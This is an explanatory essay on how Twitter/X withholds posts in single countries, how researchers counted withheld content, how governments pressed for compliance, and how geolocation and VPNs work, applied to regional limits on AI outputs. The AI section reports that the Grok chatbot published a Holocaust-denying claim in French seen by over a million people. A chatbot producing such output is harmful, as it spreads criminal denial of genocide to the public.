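# Withholding Content Country by Country, and What It Teaches About Regional Limits on AI Outputs

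## Withholding, removal and blocking told apart

Country-level withholding lets an online service follow one country's speech law without applying it worldwide. The service hides an item from users in the country whose authorities object and leaves it up everywhere else. Twitter, now X, adopted the practice in January 2012. Twitter (2012) explained that until then it could respect a country's limits only by deleting content globally. Governments and AI companies now apply the same idea to chatbots and image generators by restricting what these systems may produce, or who may use them, country by country.

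A single post can show how withholding differs from removal and blocking. Suppose a user in Ohio writes on X that no mass killing took place at Auschwitz. The statement is false, and in Germany it is a crime. Section 130(3) of the *German Criminal Code* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or a fine, for anyone who publicly approves of, denies or downplays the Nazi genocide in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. A survey of that provision in the legal periodical *JUSTICE* (2026) lists almost the same sentence among its examples of punishable denial. The post is lawful in the United States, where the First Amendment largely protects Holocaust deniers. Robert Kahn, writing in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, knows of no prosecution there.

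An author in Ohio is a realistic example. In *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) gathered 583,437 tweets that Twitter had withheld in at least one country between 2012 and mid-2020, and found that most users whose content was withheld in Germany appeared to live abroad. German prosecutors can do little to an author abroad, but they can turn to the service that carries the post or to the companies that connect Germans to the internet.

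### Four responses to one post

Removal means that the service takes the post down for users everywhere, in Ohio as well as in Munich. Often the service does this before considering German law, because it checks the post against its own rules first. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes this sequence in *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. If a reported item breaks Meta's standards and Meta removes it globally, the company replies to the authority, notifies the user and ends the process. Otherwise, lawyers review whether the item breaks local law.

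Twitter therefore kept removing accounts after 2012. By its own count, which Elmas and colleagues cite, the company withheld 3,215 accounts and 28,370 individual tweets between 2012 and July 2020. Over the same period it removed 97,987 accounts outright after legal requests, about thirty times the number it withheld.

For some material, the declared aim is worldwide removal. A framing brief from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a forum on cross-border legal problems online, gives child sexual abuse material and terrorist content as examples. For other material, the geographic reach of a restriction needs its own justification. The network's *I&J Policy Brief For Public and Private Decision-Makers* (2020) treats reach as a question of proportion, separate from whether to restrict the item at all. If X removed the Ohio post solely because German law forbids it, X would be applying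 German law to an American writer and American readers.

Withholding avoids that because X hides the post only from users it places in Germany. It is also the most transparent of the four responses. Under the policy in X's *About country withheld content*, a reader in Germany sees a notice in place of the post. X also promises to notify the author promptly and provide a copy of the request, unless a sealed court order or similar restriction forbids it. The author can then appeal or contest the demand, or do nothing and continue to reach readers elsewhere.

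In network blocking, a state bypasses the service and orders internet providers to cut off a whole site. Germany has used this method against material much like the Ohio post. In 2002 the district government of Düsseldorf ordered the roughly 80 providers in North Rhine-Westphalia to block two neo-Nazi sites run from the United States, including Stormfront, then among the most popular sites of the extreme right. *Sound and Fury Signifying Nothing* (Eberwine, 2004) notes that the order exempted access for research and education. The Düsseldorf administrative court upheld the order in 2005. According to *German court confirms blocking order ISPs* (EDRi, 2005), the judges reasoned that action against the American hosts had no prospect of success, while filtering by German providers was technically possible and reasonable.

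An order for internet providers to block a site devoted to Nazi propaganda affects little other material. The same order against X would affect mostly material it was not aimed at. On an encrypted connection, a provider can see which site a customer visits but not which page, so it would have to block every post to stop one. Elmas and colleagues make the same point about Wikipedia, which Turkey blocked in full from 2017 to January 2020 over articles it regarded as critical of the government. Lawyers and engineers call it overblocking when a restriction catches people or material that the legal demand does not cover.

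Network blocking can also leave both readers and the blocked site unaware of it. In May 2020 a court in Rome ordered Italian internet providers to block a list of sites accused of copyright violations, including Project Gutenberg, an American volunteer library of free electronic books. An analysis sent to the Italian police later identified five books on the site that were still under copyright in Italy. OONI, a volunteer-supported project that measures internet censorship, found signs of blocking on at least seven networks. According to OONI's *Italy blocks Gutenberg book publishing website*, readers saw error messages that looked like a technical fault, and the library's director learned of the block only some time afterwards.

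The last response is for the service to leave the country, as Project Gutenberg also did in Germany. The publisher S. Fischer sued it over 18 e-books by Heinrich Mann, Thomas Mann and Alfred Döblin. German copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, but the American term for works of that age runs from publication, so the books were still protected in Germany when they were out of copyright in the United States. According to Project Gutenberg's own account, *Lawsuit is Settled*, the publisher demanded removal and expressly argued that blocking was not enough. The court accepted blocking. In February 2018 the library went much further than the judgment required and blocked all of Germany from its whole collection, because it expected more claims over thousands of other titles. German readers could open the homepage, but every other page showed the message "Your IP address is blocked",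 as *Project Gutenberg blocks access from Germany* (2018) reported.

An appeal court in Frankfurt later agreed that making the works unavailable in Germany would suffice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. The parties settled in October 2021. The library reopened to Germany and now blocks only the three authors' books there, until their German copyright expires. The dispute thus began with a demand for removal, led to the library's complete withdrawal from Germany, and ended with withholding.

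If X left Germany over the Ohio post, German users would lose the entire service. They would presumably know why, since a company that leaves has good reason to explain its decision. Twitter described this possibility in 2012, when it wrote that some countries' ideas about expression differ so much from its own that "we will not be able to exist there".

A service does not always choose freely among these responses, because a government can threaten the widest restriction to obtain a narrower one. According to Meta's *Case studies*, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told the company in August 2026 to limit the spread of Threads posts about a 2025 traffic incident. The possible penalties included restrictions on access to Threads in Vietnam. Meta judged that the posts broke none of its standards, but it kept certain topics out of the list of trending subjects in Vietnam. Users there could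 still find the posts in their feeds.

### Addresses, VPNs and geoblocks

To withhold a post in Germany, X must estimate which users are there. Services usually do this from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection so that data can be sent back to it. Internet providers hold these numbers in batches, and a service can look up the country where a batch is probably in use, though the result is sometimes wrong.

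A geoblock is any restriction that a service applies based on where it believes the user is. Withholding is a geoblock on one post or account, but a geoblock can also cover an entire site, as when Project Gutenberg closed its site to Germany. Network blocking is not a geoblock, because an internet provider runs the lines to its customers' homes and doesn't have to guess where they are.

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else, and the sites the user visits see that computer's IP address. TechRadar's *The EU becomes the latest authority to signal that VPNs are next* explains that the user appears to be browsing from another country. A reader in Munich who connects through a computer in Chicago can open the Ohio post as if Germany had no law on the subject. Most VPN use has nothing to do with such posts. Internet Society's *Community Consultation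 Open on VPN Restrictions Policy Brief* (2026) calls VPNs important tools for security and privacy, and says some governments try to ban or limit them partly because they get around geoblocks.

A leak occurs when restricted material reaches someone in the country where the restriction applies, whether by mistake or by design. Network blocks also leak, sometimes even to users without a VPN. Most Italian providers blocked Project Gutenberg by tampering with the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into an IP address, so anyone using a different DNS server could still reach the site. On Vodafone Italia's network, 43 percent of OONI's 333 tests got through, apparently for this reason. The volunteers who run these tests know more about DNS settings than most people, so the share of ordinary Italians who got through was probably lower.

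### Restricting an answer that does not exist yet

All the material discussed so far, including the post, the books and the neo-Nazi sites, existed before anyone objected to it, so an official could identify it. A chatbot generates its answer only when someone asks, and the next person to ask may get different wording.

An incident in France shows the difference. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on X, generated a post in French repeating an old claim of Holocaust deniers, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were used for disinfection against typhus. Over a million people saw it, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, as it is in Germany, and Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include Grok's output. Later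 Grok posts retracted the claim, as PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* reports. Investigating judges took charge of the wider case in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

Grok's answer appeared on X as a public post, so X could have withheld it in France like any other post. But that would not have affected Grok's next answer to the same question. To prevent another such answer, the developer has to block a kind of answer in advance, here the denial of Nazi genocide, for every user it identifies as being in France. This requires software that compares each request or draft reply with a description of what the law forbids. Twitter rejected this approach for posts in 2012, when it dismissed filtering before publication as "neither desirable nor realistic" and promised to act only on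 specific legal requests.

A description of forbidden content is harder to apply than a list. A pupil who asks what Holocaust deniers claim, and why they are wrong, needs an answer that repeats the false claim in order to refute it. If the developer's description is too broad, the chatbot will refuse to answer the pupil, and if it is too narrow, the chatbot may produce a paraphrase of the denial. In Germany, section 130(3) covers statements made "publicly or in a meeting", and a reply to one person in a private chat may be neither. Notice also works differently for a chatbot. When X withholds a post, it can inform the author and label the gap on the page. A chatbot's refusal has no outside author to inform, and unless the developer explains the refusal, the user cannot tell a legal restriction from company policy.

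The contrast is not absolute. In Vietnam, Meta restricted topics rather than listed posts, so platforms have some experience of restricting content by kind. But Meta only stopped promoting those topics, so an error there affects how prominent a post is, while an error in a chatbot's filter affects whether the user gets an answer at all.

AI is now subject to two kinds of rule. One, the output restriction, governs what a model may produce for users in a given country. X announced such a restriction in January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress others in photographs. It said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images are illegal, DW reported. Legislators can also restrict outputs. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test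 for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

An access restriction governs whether people in a given country may use an AI service at all, or for a given purpose. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that the two countries became the first to block Grok that same January. The blocks covered the whole service, so residents could not use it for homework or translation either. Here too, governments used a wide restriction to obtain a narrower one. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks and Indonesia about a week later, once X had added safeguards, according to *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

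People who want limits on AI to vary by country can copy a practice that is almost fifteen years old, but users can get around it in seconds with a VPN. Elmas and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 100,000 tweets withheld between 2013 and 2015, which found that withholding did not keep the content from reaching a broader audience. German judges still accepted a geoblock in the Project Gutenberg case. But a reader in Munich who gets around X's restriction sees one more false post, while a user who gets around a restriction on an image generator can make as many forbidden pictures as the system allows and send them to anyone. It is therefore unclear whether a practice whose gaps have been tolerated for posts and books is a good model for AI.

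## How Twitter withholds posts in one country

Twitter announced country-level withholding on January 26, 2012, with no case yet waiting. It was expanding abroad and expected to enter countries that allow less speech than the United States, such as France and Germany, which ban pro-Nazi content. The next day, in answer to users' questions, it said that it wanted to handle legal requests "in the least restrictive way" and that visible notices would let users judge whether it lived up to its ideals. Many users saw only censorship. *Known Unknowns*, a 2015 study of Twitter in Turkey by Tanash, Chen and colleagues, describes the protest hashtags that followed, such as #TwitterCensored.

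Twitter first used the tool nine months later. In October 2012 German police asked it to block @hannoverticker, the account of Besseres Hannover, a far-right group that the authorities had banned and whose assets they had seized. Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, reported that Twitter hid the account in Germany and left it up everywhere else. The company's general counsel, Alex Macgillivray, announced the decision on Twitter and linked to a copy of the police request. This was an easy case, close to the example Twitter had given in January. Global Voices also pointed to a harder case, in which a government has a dissident's posts hidden from people in that country while readers abroad can still see them.

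### From request to notice

Withholding starts with a request that names exact posts or accounts. Twitter's *Country withheld content*, a page of instructions for officials, described a process much like Meta's. After Twitter found that the content did not break its own rules, an authority could ask for withholding through a web form. Other authorized reporters had to fax or mail their request to San Francisco.

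If a post fails the first check because it breaks Twitter's rules, the company removes it worldwide and doesn't count it as withheld, even if a government reported it. Twitter's transparency reports originally left out such cases altogether. The company began including them in 2016, as Twitter's *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content* explains.

Next, Twitter reviews the request. The 2014 version of its policy, *Country Withheld Content*, required "a valid and properly scoped request from an authorized entity". This is mostly a test of form, covering whether the sender has the power to make the demand and whether the demand is specific enough, but not whether the law behind it is good. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists broader grounds for objection. X may contest demands that are legally defective or too broad, or that appear to burden free expression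 impermissibly.

Twitter stores each post as a record with separate fields for the text, the author and other details. If Twitter accepts the request to withhold a post, it adds a field named "withheld_in_countries", which lists the codes of the countries where the post is hidden, such as TR for Turkey. Nothing else about the post changes. To withhold a whole account, Twitter adds the field to the account's record. When someone tries to open a withheld post, the software compares the listed codes with the country it has assigned to that person. According to the 2014 policy, Twitter took the country from the IP address, but Tanash and colleagues found that it depended on a location setting users could change themselves.

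Outside programs could read the same field through Twitter's API, an interface that lets other software request data. A researcher in Texas could therefore check whether Twitter was hiding a given post in Turkey. Nearly all independent counts of withheld posts depend on this field.

A viewer in the affected country sees a notice in place of the post. In 2012 it read "Tweet withheld", or "@Username withheld" for an account. In December 2017 Twitter introduced two versions. One is for content withheld because of a valid legal demand, such as a court order. The other is for content withheld under "local law(s)" after someone filed a report through special support channels. The second version probably reflects laws like Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required large networks to handle complaints from ordinary users. Under such a law, Twitter may hide a post that no judge or official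 has reviewed.

Twitter emails the author a notice that names the source of the request. Twitter's *Legal request FAQs* suggests that the author might hire a lawyer and go to court. For many authors, a court challenge has little chance of success. Abdülhamit Bilici was the last editor-in-chief of *Zaman*, a Turkish newspaper that the state seized and closed, and he later lived in exile in the United States. In August 2016, an Ankara court ordered his account blocked, along with dozens of other accounts and websites, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' investigation *How Turkey silences journalists online, one removal request at a time*. Bilici would have had to contest the order in the same court system that issued it.

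In the last step of the original design, Twitter sent a copy of the request to Chilling Effects, a public archive of legal demands against online content, unless the law forbade it. The archive, which Google and other companies also used, is now called Lumen and is based at Harvard University. Publishing the requests lets outsiders see which authority wanted a post hidden and on what grounds.

The archive was never complete. Tanash and colleagues found only 33 notices from Twitter in it when the company's own statistics listed 108 requests. From 2014 Twitter also obscured some details about the agencies behind the requests. Elmas and colleagues add that the archive is awkward to use, because a reader has to request access to the legal demand, solve a CAPTCHA, and open a PDF to find a single withheld post. In April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter stopped sending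 copies to Lumen.

### Counting withheld posts

Because the country code was public, researchers could compare what Twitter withheld with what it disclosed. They found far more withheld content than Twitter had reported, though part of the difference is because they and Twitter counted different things.

Tanash and colleagues chose Turkey because it seemed to use the tool vigorously. They first extracted 2,473 distinct post numbers from the archive's Turkish notices published by the end of March 2015. Of those posts, 1,340 were still publicly available on Twitter, and 1,155 of these carried the Turkish code. The researchers concluded that Twitter had granted at least 86 percent of the Turkish requests they could trace.

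That percentage probably overstates how compliant Twitter was. X's *Legal Demands*, a report on early 2020, describes the copies in Lumen as demands that had led Twitter to withhold content. If Twitter was already sending Lumen only those demands in 2015, the archive would show a high compliance rate no matter how many demands the company refused. Twitter's own statistics suggest a much lower rate. According to CPJ, Twitter complied fully or partly with 24 percent of Turkish demands between 2014 and 2017, and with about 9 percent of those from the rest of the world.

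The researchers then looked for withheld posts beyond the archive. From October 2014 to January 2015 they collected 17 million posts sent from the areas of Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir. Because Twitter takes time to act on a request, they fetched the same posts again in February and March, and found that 3,258 had been withheld. Following users who had already had posts withheld, and then those users' followers, brought the total to over a quarter of a million. Twitter had disclosed 2,003 withheld posts in Turkey for all of 2014.

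Much of this gap seems to come from how Twitter counts withheld accounts. When Twitter withholds an account in a country, all of the account's posts become invisible there, but Twitter appears to count one withheld account and no withheld posts. Tanash and colleagues confirmed this by hand for Brazil and Germany, though not for every country. This method can leave a very large number of posts uncounted. Twitter reported 79 withheld accounts in Turkey for 2014, and an active account can hold thousands of posts. CPJ later identified at least 59 withheld accounts of journalists and media outlets in Turkey, and put the number of their censored posts at more than 1.5 million.

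Retweets also widen the gap, because a retweet of a withheld post carries the code too. *The Decline of Social Media Censorship and the Rise of Self-Censorship*, a follow-up study by Tanash, Chen and colleagues, covered posts from July 15 to November 1, 2016, the months after a failed military coup, and left out wholly withheld accounts. The researchers found 142,492 withheld posts, of which 96 percent were retweets. After they removed duplicates, 6,402 different posts remained, while Twitter's report for the second half of that year listed 489.

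Even after both corrections, the researchers found about thirteen times as many posts as Twitter disclosed. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. If Twitter withheld a post in 2015 and someone retweeted it in 2016, the post would be among the researchers' 6,402 but not Twitter's 489. Tanash and colleagues still warned other researchers not to treat Twitter's figures as a reliable source.

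Elmas and colleagues applied the method worldwide. They searched an archive of a random 1 percent of all posts between September 2011 and June 2020 for the country code and found 583,437 withheld posts by 155,715 users. That scales up to roughly 58 million posts, while Twitter's official count for almost the same period was 28,370. Again, the two figures measure different things. About 65 percent of the posts in the dataset are retweets, and nearly half of those still withheld in December 2020 came from wholly withheld accounts. The 58 million figure is therefore a better guide to how much material users in the affected countries could not see, while Twitter's count is closer to the number of separate decisions it made about single posts.

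Wholly withheld accounts were harder to find, because the 1 percent sample did not record whether an entire account was withheld. In December 2020 the researchers looked up the current status of all 155,715 users, but about a quarter were no longer on the platform. For these, and for accounts that Twitter had since restored, they looked for retweets that carried the code when the original post did not. Hiding a retweet is pointless if the original stays visible, so Twitter had most likely withheld the retweeting user's whole account. Some of these retweets were of posts by Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey, which governments were unlikely to have targeted.

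The inference identified 77.6 percent of the accounts the researchers already knew to be withheld. They then searched those accounts' contacts and added a list compiled by BuzzFeed News journalists, which brought the total to 4,301. Twitter had reported 3,215 up to July 2020. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the researchers kept collecting until December, but here they are of similar size.

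Five countries account for 98 percent of the posts: Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia. Elmas and colleagues examined the most common hashtags and links to see what each country restricted. In Turkey, many concerned the Turkish army's 2018 capture of Afrin, a Kurdish-held town in Syria. The main subject in India was Kashmir, and in Russia it was Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organization that Russia classes as terrorist. The accounts withheld in Germany and France mostly appeared to promote far-right content, with white supremacist and anti-Muslim themes. Twitter thus used the same tool to enforce European hate-speech laws and to hide posts about a war from people in Turkey, which was fighting in it.

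Twitter can also withhold accounts in several countries at once. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU decided to restrict Russian state media. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) identified 38 Russian accounts, including those of Russia Today and Sputnik, that Twitter withheld in every EU country and the United Kingdom.

### How governments gained compliance

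Between January 2012 and June 2013, Turkish authorities sent Twitter 14 requests concerning 46 accounts. Twitter withheld no accounts or posts in response, according to figures compiled by Tanash and colleagues. In March 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, ordered a block on all of Twitter because the company had not carried out Turkish court orders. He also demanded that Twitter open an office in Turkey, but it declined.

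The block lasted about two weeks. Turkey's highest court rejected it as a violation of freedom of expression, but by then the government had a way to get posts withheld. Twitter had withheld content in Turkey for the first time, and Deputy Prime Minister Beşir Atalay told reporters that "Twitter now toes the line". Twitter reported withholding no posts in Turkey in 2013, 183 in the first half of 2014 and 1,820 in the second half.

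After that, Twitter refused most Turkish demands through 2017 and took some to court, but Turkish judges accepted less than 3 percent of its objections, according to CPJ. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had criticized the Turkish system, in which "peace judges" rule on internet blocking and other peace judges hear the appeals. Despite these refusals, by the end of 2017 Turkey accounted for 82 percent of all the accounts Twitter had ever withheld.

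Colin Crowell, then Twitter's head of global public policy, defended the tool to CPJ much as Twitter had in 2012, by pointing out that the alternative was global removal. This is a good argument if Twitter has already decided to obey an order, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to obey, since Twitter could also refuse and risk another block. Withholding makes it easier for the company to obey because readers abroad lose nothing, so it may make refusal less likely.

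The best-known Turkish case happened under Musk's ownership. In March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, whom many regard as Erdoğan's main rival, and within days his party made him its presidential candidate. X later withheld his main account, which had almost 10 million followers, inside Turkey, and it challenged the blocking order in court. Sources disagree on when X withheld the account. Stanciuc (2026), in *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu's campaign account*, gives May 2025, while Çetinkaya and Elmas give March.

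The same thing happened in the summer of 2026. A Turkish court cited national security and public order and ordered X to restrict İmamoğlu's campaign account, which had around 225,000 followers. Stanciuc reports that X complied, publicly disagreed with the order, and began legal proceedings. İmamoğlu was still in prison awaiting trial. Because X hides an account before it challenges the order, voters may be unable to read a candidate's account during the weeks that matter most, even if X eventually wins. People outside Turkey could still see İmamoğlu's account, but most of them can't vote in Turkish elections.

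In October 2026 international and Turkish journalists' organizations urged X to refuse any order against journalists or media outlets that did not come from regular court proceedings, according to The News International's *X faces pressure to reject Turkey’s broad requests to block accounts* (2026). Their request concerns the stage at which X reviews orders. Amendments to Turkey's internet law in 2014 let officials block sites without going to court, so an order can be valid under Turkish law even if no judge has examined it.

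Brazil used the same method as Turkey, but the order came from a judge. Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts, and the company refused to comply or to name a legal representative in the country. At the end of August 2024, he ordered all of X blocked, which affected an estimated 22 million users, according to FIRE, an American free-speech organization. X returned in October after blocking the accounts, paying its fines and appointing a representative.

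Brazil also exposed a weakness in X's system of notices, which is that the government demanding a suspension can limit what X discloses. Moraes often issued his orders under seal, and FIRE complains that they did not disclose why he wanted an account suspended. A sealed order also releases X from its promise to notify the author. As a result, an account may disappear without its readers or its owner being able to learn why.

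Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act allows the government to order services to block content on grounds such as national security and public order. In 2022 Twitter challenged a series of these orders in the Karnataka High Court, arguing, among other things, that the government should give reasons and that blocking whole accounts was disproportionate. The court dismissed the case in June 2023 and ordered the company to pay 5 million rupees. The company, by then renamed X, sued again in 2025 over Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms, and lost in the same court that September.

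The orders continued in early 2026, when several users reported that X and Meta had blocked their posts or accounts in India under section 69A. Those on X received automated messages that mentioned a legal demand from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology but did not explain what was supposedly illegal about the post, which a user needs to know to contest an order. The title of *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, sums up the complaint.

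### What X still discloses

X now grants a much larger share of government demands than Twitter did. Twitter received about 42,200 demands in the first half of 2020 and complied with 31.2 percent, according to Elmas and colleagues. A year later the rate was 54 percent, the South China Morning Post reported, and 95 percent of the demands came from five countries. X's first report under Musk, covering early 2024, showed a rate of 70 percent, according to Social Media Today. In the second half of 2024, X received 97,006 removal requests and acted on 79,438, or 82 percent.

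Japan sent 71 percent of the requests in that last period, so it dominates the worldwide average compliance rate, but the average without Japan is still about 78 percent. The rate for Turkey rose from 24 percent between 2014 and 2017 to 68 percent in early 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), and to 86 percent in late 2024. The rate for EU requests was even higher, at 90 percent.

The cause of the rise is less clear. X may have become more willing to obey, which would conflict with Musk's promises of free speech. Authorities may also have learned to send requests that meet X's formal requirements, or may have reported more material that broke X's own rules. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations, because X's compliance rate combines withheld accounts, withheld posts and removals under its terms of service. The report for late 2024 gives only the total,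 so readers cannot tell how much of the material stayed visible in other countries. That continued visibility was the main advantage Twitter claimed for withholding in 2012.

Twitter's earlier reports gave more information on this point. The report for early 2020 said the company had used the tool in 18 countries so far, and in nine of them during that half-year. It also linked to copies of selected demands in the Lumen archive. The late-2024 report repeats the promise to send authors a copy of the request but does not mention Lumen.

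As of December 2026, the report for late 2024 appears to be X's latest worldwide account of government removal requests. More recent figures exist where a law requires them. An EU regulation on terrorist content requires X to act on an order within one hour and publish yearly statistics. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists 15 orders, which led X to act against three accounts and 12 posts. X normally withholds such material across the EU, but the published total again combines withholding with removal.

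X has begun to give individual users more information in place of detailed reports. On August 15, 2026, Musk wrote that "any censorship required by governments is now clearly visible", according to exchange4media's *Elon Musk says X to make govt content takedown requests more visible*. Free Press Journal's *X Will Publicly Display Government Content Takedown Requests* (2026) reported that X planned to show which agency had made a request and, where available, its legal grounds.

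In September, X followed with a more modest addition to "Under the Hood", a tool that shows users how X treats their posts. The tool now also shows whether X has limited an account or post to comply with local law, and which country asked, according to Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026). This helps users distinguish a legal restriction from "shadowbanning", in which a platform quietly makes someone's posts less visible. But only some accounts have the tool, and it presents the information in JSON, a data format that most people find hard to read, as Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) points out.

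Looking up a single account still doesn't show the overall scale of withholding. In Turkey, the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) found that the authorities had issued blocking orders against at least 4,947 X accounts between September and November 2026, including 2,810 in November alone, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026). The targets included journalists, LGBTI+ groups, and accounts that posted about the COP31 climate summit. İFÖD counted orders, so its figures do not show how many of these accounts X withheld.

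## How a service decides which country a user is in

Besides the IP address, a service can use signals such as a phone's GPS reading, the country listed on an account, or a payment card. An IP address is tied to a connection, a GPS reading to a device, and a payment card to a bank's customer. These signals nearly always indicate the same country for someone at home, but they may differ for anyone who travels, emigrates or uses a VPN.

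### What each signal shows

Most services start with the IP address, because every connection has one and the user doesn't have to do anything. But the databases that match addresses to places give each range of addresses a single location, so if an internet provider spreads one range over a large area, many of its customers will appear to be in the wrong place.

The databases usually get the country right. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four major ones against 37,302 observations from schools and measuring devices at known locations in 175 countries. Each database chose the wrong country in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Conditions were favorable because the researchers left out addresses that appeared in several places at once, partly to exclude VPNs. The errors also clustered, and two of the databases located Fiji's satellite internet users in the United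 States. A service that relied on either would apply American restrictions to those users instead of Fiji's.

Within a country, location databases are much less accurate for phones on mobile networks than for fixed lines. The median distance between the true and the listed position was 179 to 207 kilometers on mobile networks, depending on the database, compared with 3 to 16 kilometers on fixed lines. An error of 200 kilometers usually leaves a user in the right country, but it can easily put an American in the wrong state.

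GPS is far more precise. A phone can calculate its own position from satellite signals to within a few meters, and indoors it can use nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. But the service learns the position only from the phone, so the user can refuse permission or install an app that reports a false location.

Other signals show a person's ties to a country. Users often choose the country setting on their account themselves. A phone number starts with a country code, and the first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, but people keep both when they move abroad. Many people also never change the region of their app store account. Identity documents are the hardest of these to fake, but a German passport doesn't show whether its holder is in Germany.

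A VPN changes none of these ties, so they can expose a user who is hiding behind one. Huo (2025), reporting for NPR, describes accounts that appeared to belong to British citizens commenting on Scottish independence. The researcher Darren Linvill had long suspected that the Iranian government controlled them. When X began to publish location details, one of the accounts showed "Connected via Iran Android App".

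### Servers that seem to be elsewhere

When a user connects through a VPN, the service detects the VPN server's location instead of the user's, and even that location may be false. VPN companies advertise servers in countries where they have none. According to *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of how VPNs distort internet measurements, they do this through entries in location databases. Many of these databases list whatever country an IP address's owner declares, so a server in Miami can be listed as being in the Bahamas.

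Response times can show that a VPN server isn't in the country its provider claims. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, tested 20 popular VPNs and found that 17 sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they claimed. ExpressVPN's "Bahamas" server answered a computer in Miami in 0.15 milliseconds. Light travels only 45 kilometers in that time, and the signal had to go there and back, so the server was at most 23 kilometers away. The nearest Bahamian islands are about 80 kilometers from Miami.

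Dowling and colleagues also found that widely used databases put about 8,000 of roughly 150,000 VPN addresses, or about 5 percent, in the wrong country. They work for IPinfo, which sells a competing database, and they treated IPinfo's measurements as correct. But academic researchers had already found that many VPN servers are not in the countries their providers advertise. Zack Weinberg of Carnegie Mellon University noticed this while using VPNs to study censorship (Tkacik, *As Advertised?*, 2018). Of the 2,269 servers in the resulting study, at least a third were definitely not in the advertised country and another third probably were not, according to *All of them claim to be the best* (2022). *ICLab* (2019), which describes a platform for measuring censorship, reports that the platform's VPN suppliers advertised servers in 216 countries, but a deliberately cautious test could confirm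 55.

A reader in Munich who selects "Bahamas" in a VPN gets around X's German restriction whether the VPN's server is in Nassau or Miami. Measuring the server's location more accurately would not reveal the reader's. To catch such a user, X would have to recognize that the address belongs to a VPN. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) explains that lists of VPN addresses are unreliable because addresses change hands often, so a list misses some VPNs and blocks people who aren't using one.

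### From Twitter's country setting to X's country labels

Tanash and colleagues found that Twitter withheld posts based on the country in a user's settings, which the user could change. A reader in Turkey in 2015 may therefore not have needed a VPN to see a withheld post. The researchers opened a post that Twitter was withholding in Turkey, first with an ordinary browser at their university in the United States and then through a proxy server in Turkey, which made the request appear to come from there. The post was visible both times. When they set the country in Twitter's settings to Turkey, the withholding notice replaced the post, although they were still in the United States.

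Twitter kept the country setting in a cookie, a small file in the user's browser. A reader in Istanbul could undo the withholding by choosing another country from a menu. Tanash and colleagues also noticed at least seven people with large followings who kept posting from inside Turkey after Twitter had withheld their entire accounts there. Some of their readers may have known how to change the setting, but the researchers found no instructions for doing so online, only guides to VPNs and to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

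The test was small and covered Twitter as it worked in 2015. Tanash and colleagues expected governments to press the company for stricter location checks, and users to respond by turning to VPNs. Once no signal was reliable, they expected governments to demand worldwide removal or ban the service. That has not happened in Turkey, where X was still withholding accounts in the summer of 2026.

X has since revealed more about the location data it holds. On November 21, 2025, it began rolling out "About this account", a panel that includes the country where an account is based. Errors appeared immediately, and Fortune (2025) reported that the panel placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an older database process for some mistakes, according to Social Media Today. He said the country where an account was created could also be wrong if its owner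 had signed up through a VPN or on a device whose traffic passed through another region's servers.

X also warns viewers when an account may be using a VPN, and these warnings can be wrong too. Verma (2025), in *X’s New “Account Based In” Warning Is Confusing Users*, found that X correctly listed two accounts as based in India but added a message that "one of our partners" had detected a possible proxy. X evidently gets some of its location data from other companies.

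The labels are a poor guide to how X withholds posts today. A label describes where an account has been based over time, and X delays and randomizes label updates to protect privacy, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025). To withhold a post, X needs to know where the viewer is at that moment. It could use the same data for both purposes, but the labels don't show whether it does.

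### How American betting sites check location

Licensed online gambling in the United States shows how much more a service can do to locate users when the law requires it. Each state decides whether to allow online betting, so a licensed site may have to accept a bet from one side of a street and refuse it from the other.

The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Geolocation* standard restricts how betting sites use IP addresses to locate users. A site must ignore IP addresses on mobile connections and may not use them as its main evidence on other connections. It has to rely on more precise data and allow for that data's margin of error. If the margin extends across the state line or into a buffer zone beside it, the site must be able to refuse the bet.

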